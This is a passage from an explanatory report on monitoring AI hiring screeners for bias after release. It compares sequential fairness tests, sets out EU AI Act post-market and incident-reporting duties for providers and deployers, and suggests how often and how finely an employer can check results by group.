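Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level at each new check kept false alarms low when conditions were stable, but usually took longer to find real unfairness. In an experiment on census data, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method still detected the change and stayed within its guaranteed false-alarm rate, while even the corrected ordinary test sometimes exceeded its limit. The betting method is not guaranteed to catch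 unfairness that appears and then disappears.

The CUSUM chart is the better early warning for the employer because a false alarm leads to only a few days of investigation. The betting test with a tolerance is better when the employer needs evidence against its provider and wants to keep checking until it has enough.

More recent work confirms that results near the tolerance are hard to settle. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed a test that can stop early with a pass or a failure, or end as inconclusive after at most 4,000 cases. They ran it 20 times on each model with a five-point tolerance. When selection rates differed by about 17 points, the test found the violation in every run, after about 200 cases on average. When true positive rates differed by about eight points, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive. Unlike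 the betting method, this test has no proven limit on its false-alarm rate, and in one setting it failed an acceptable model in two of 20 runs.

None of these experiments monitored a system in live use. Roy and colleagues say that little research has applied such methods to fairness in clinical AI. The mathematics is sound, but hardly any evidence shows how well a busy personnel department or hospital would respond to the alarms.

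### What the AI Act requires after release

The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2024 divides the work between the two parties:

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15(4) | Provider | Reduce feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release |
| 26(5) and (6) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks, suspend use when necessary, and keep logs |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life |
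| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

The rule on feedback loops addresses the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", but it covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release. A screener that learns from each recruiter's decision clearly falls under it. A provider that releases a newly trained version of its screener once a year could argue that the rule does not apply, although the same feedback loop exists. Article 10 still requires that provider to examine its training data for bias.

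Under Article 26, the employer must monitor the screener according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think that using the screener as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the supervising authority "without undue delay", and suspend use. That wording probably gives the employer time to check whether an alarm comes from a data error, but not to wait for another quarter's figures.

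The employer must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short for monitoring bias, because the employer could not compare results with the same season last year and would have deleted the scores before most performance reviews. The employer should keep the logs longer if data-protection law allows it.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems actively and systematically, so they cannot just wait for complaints. They must also have a written plan. The law firm Steptoe reports that the 2026 amendments kept this duty but no longer require the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for recruitment systems apply. Providers therefore have considerable freedom over which groups to monitor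 and how often. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists drift detection, which checks whether the data have changed, among the checks for Article 15. Drift detection is worth doing, but it can flag changes that do not widen any gap between groups and miss a gap that widens because recruiters behave differently.

A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. The provider should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before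 correcting anything.

If the employer discovers the incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting duties pass to the employer. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider that does not answer within 24 hours counts as unreachable.

It is less clear when bias becomes a serious incident. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on the question. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, and it gives discriminatory recruitment software as an example. Another firm, Hunton, says misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy can count as incidents or malfunctions.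 Eight lost places a month at one employer might not be "large scale", but the same fault at 100 employers probably would be, and only the provider could notice that it was happening at all of them.

Makers of medical devices may have to comply with Articles 72 and 73 sooner than they expect. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products, two years before the main high-risk rules for those products.

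### When neither party has the whole picture

After release, the provider usually does not know applicants' ethnicity, who was hired or how they performed. The employer cannot inspect the model and may not know that it has been updated. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, which does not guarantee that the provider will receive what it needs.

The contract can close much of this gap. The provider should announce every update in advance, log the version behind each score and keep the previous version available. The employer can then send the provider monthly counts by group, without names or individual ethnicity data. Suppose ten employers like this one use the same settings and an update cuts Black women's rate by ten percentage points at each. In the first month, one employer would see a fall of about two standard errors, while the provider would see a fall of about six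 because its combined figures include 800 Black women.

Access to the model's scores can also reduce the number of cases an auditor needs, but not always. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared selection rates in census data, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions needed 2,349 cases on average to detect a nine-point gap, while one who saw the model's raw output, before its conversion into a probability, needed 708. For true positive rates, seeing the raw output did not consistently reduce the number of cases needed. Comparing scores also measures something slightly different from comparing decisions, since two groups can have different average scores and still pass the cut-off equally often. The employer should ask for the scores and continue to test the decisions.

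Either the provider or the deployer may have caused the bias. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that bias can result from a deployer's actions, such as moving the cut-off in the earlier example. A deployer that goes further and substantially modifies the system becomes its provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

### How finely to monitor, and when

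The employer can't examine every subgroup every month, but it can vary the granularity:

| When | How finely to break down the results |
|---|---|
| Every month | The five main groups, across all jobs |
| Every year | All listed groups by job, site and stage, plus a search for unexpected gaps |
| After an update or a new cut-off | Every listed group, job and stage, with the old and new versions side by side |

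An employer can detect the smallest differences after changing the system, because it can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past applications instead of waiting for new applicants. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 Black women in that pool lose their place under the new version and 20 gain one, a net fall of four percentage points. Because the applicants are the same, only those 80 changed decisions matter, and the fall is about 4.5 standard errors. The same fall between two separate years of applicants would be only about two standard errors.

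This comparison can show what an update does, but not what happens when new kinds of people apply, so the employer has to continue the monthly chart as well. Some groups are too small to chart. For example, only about four users of assistive software apply each month. For such groups, the employer should run its stored test CVs after every update and have somebody read each complaint the day it arrives.
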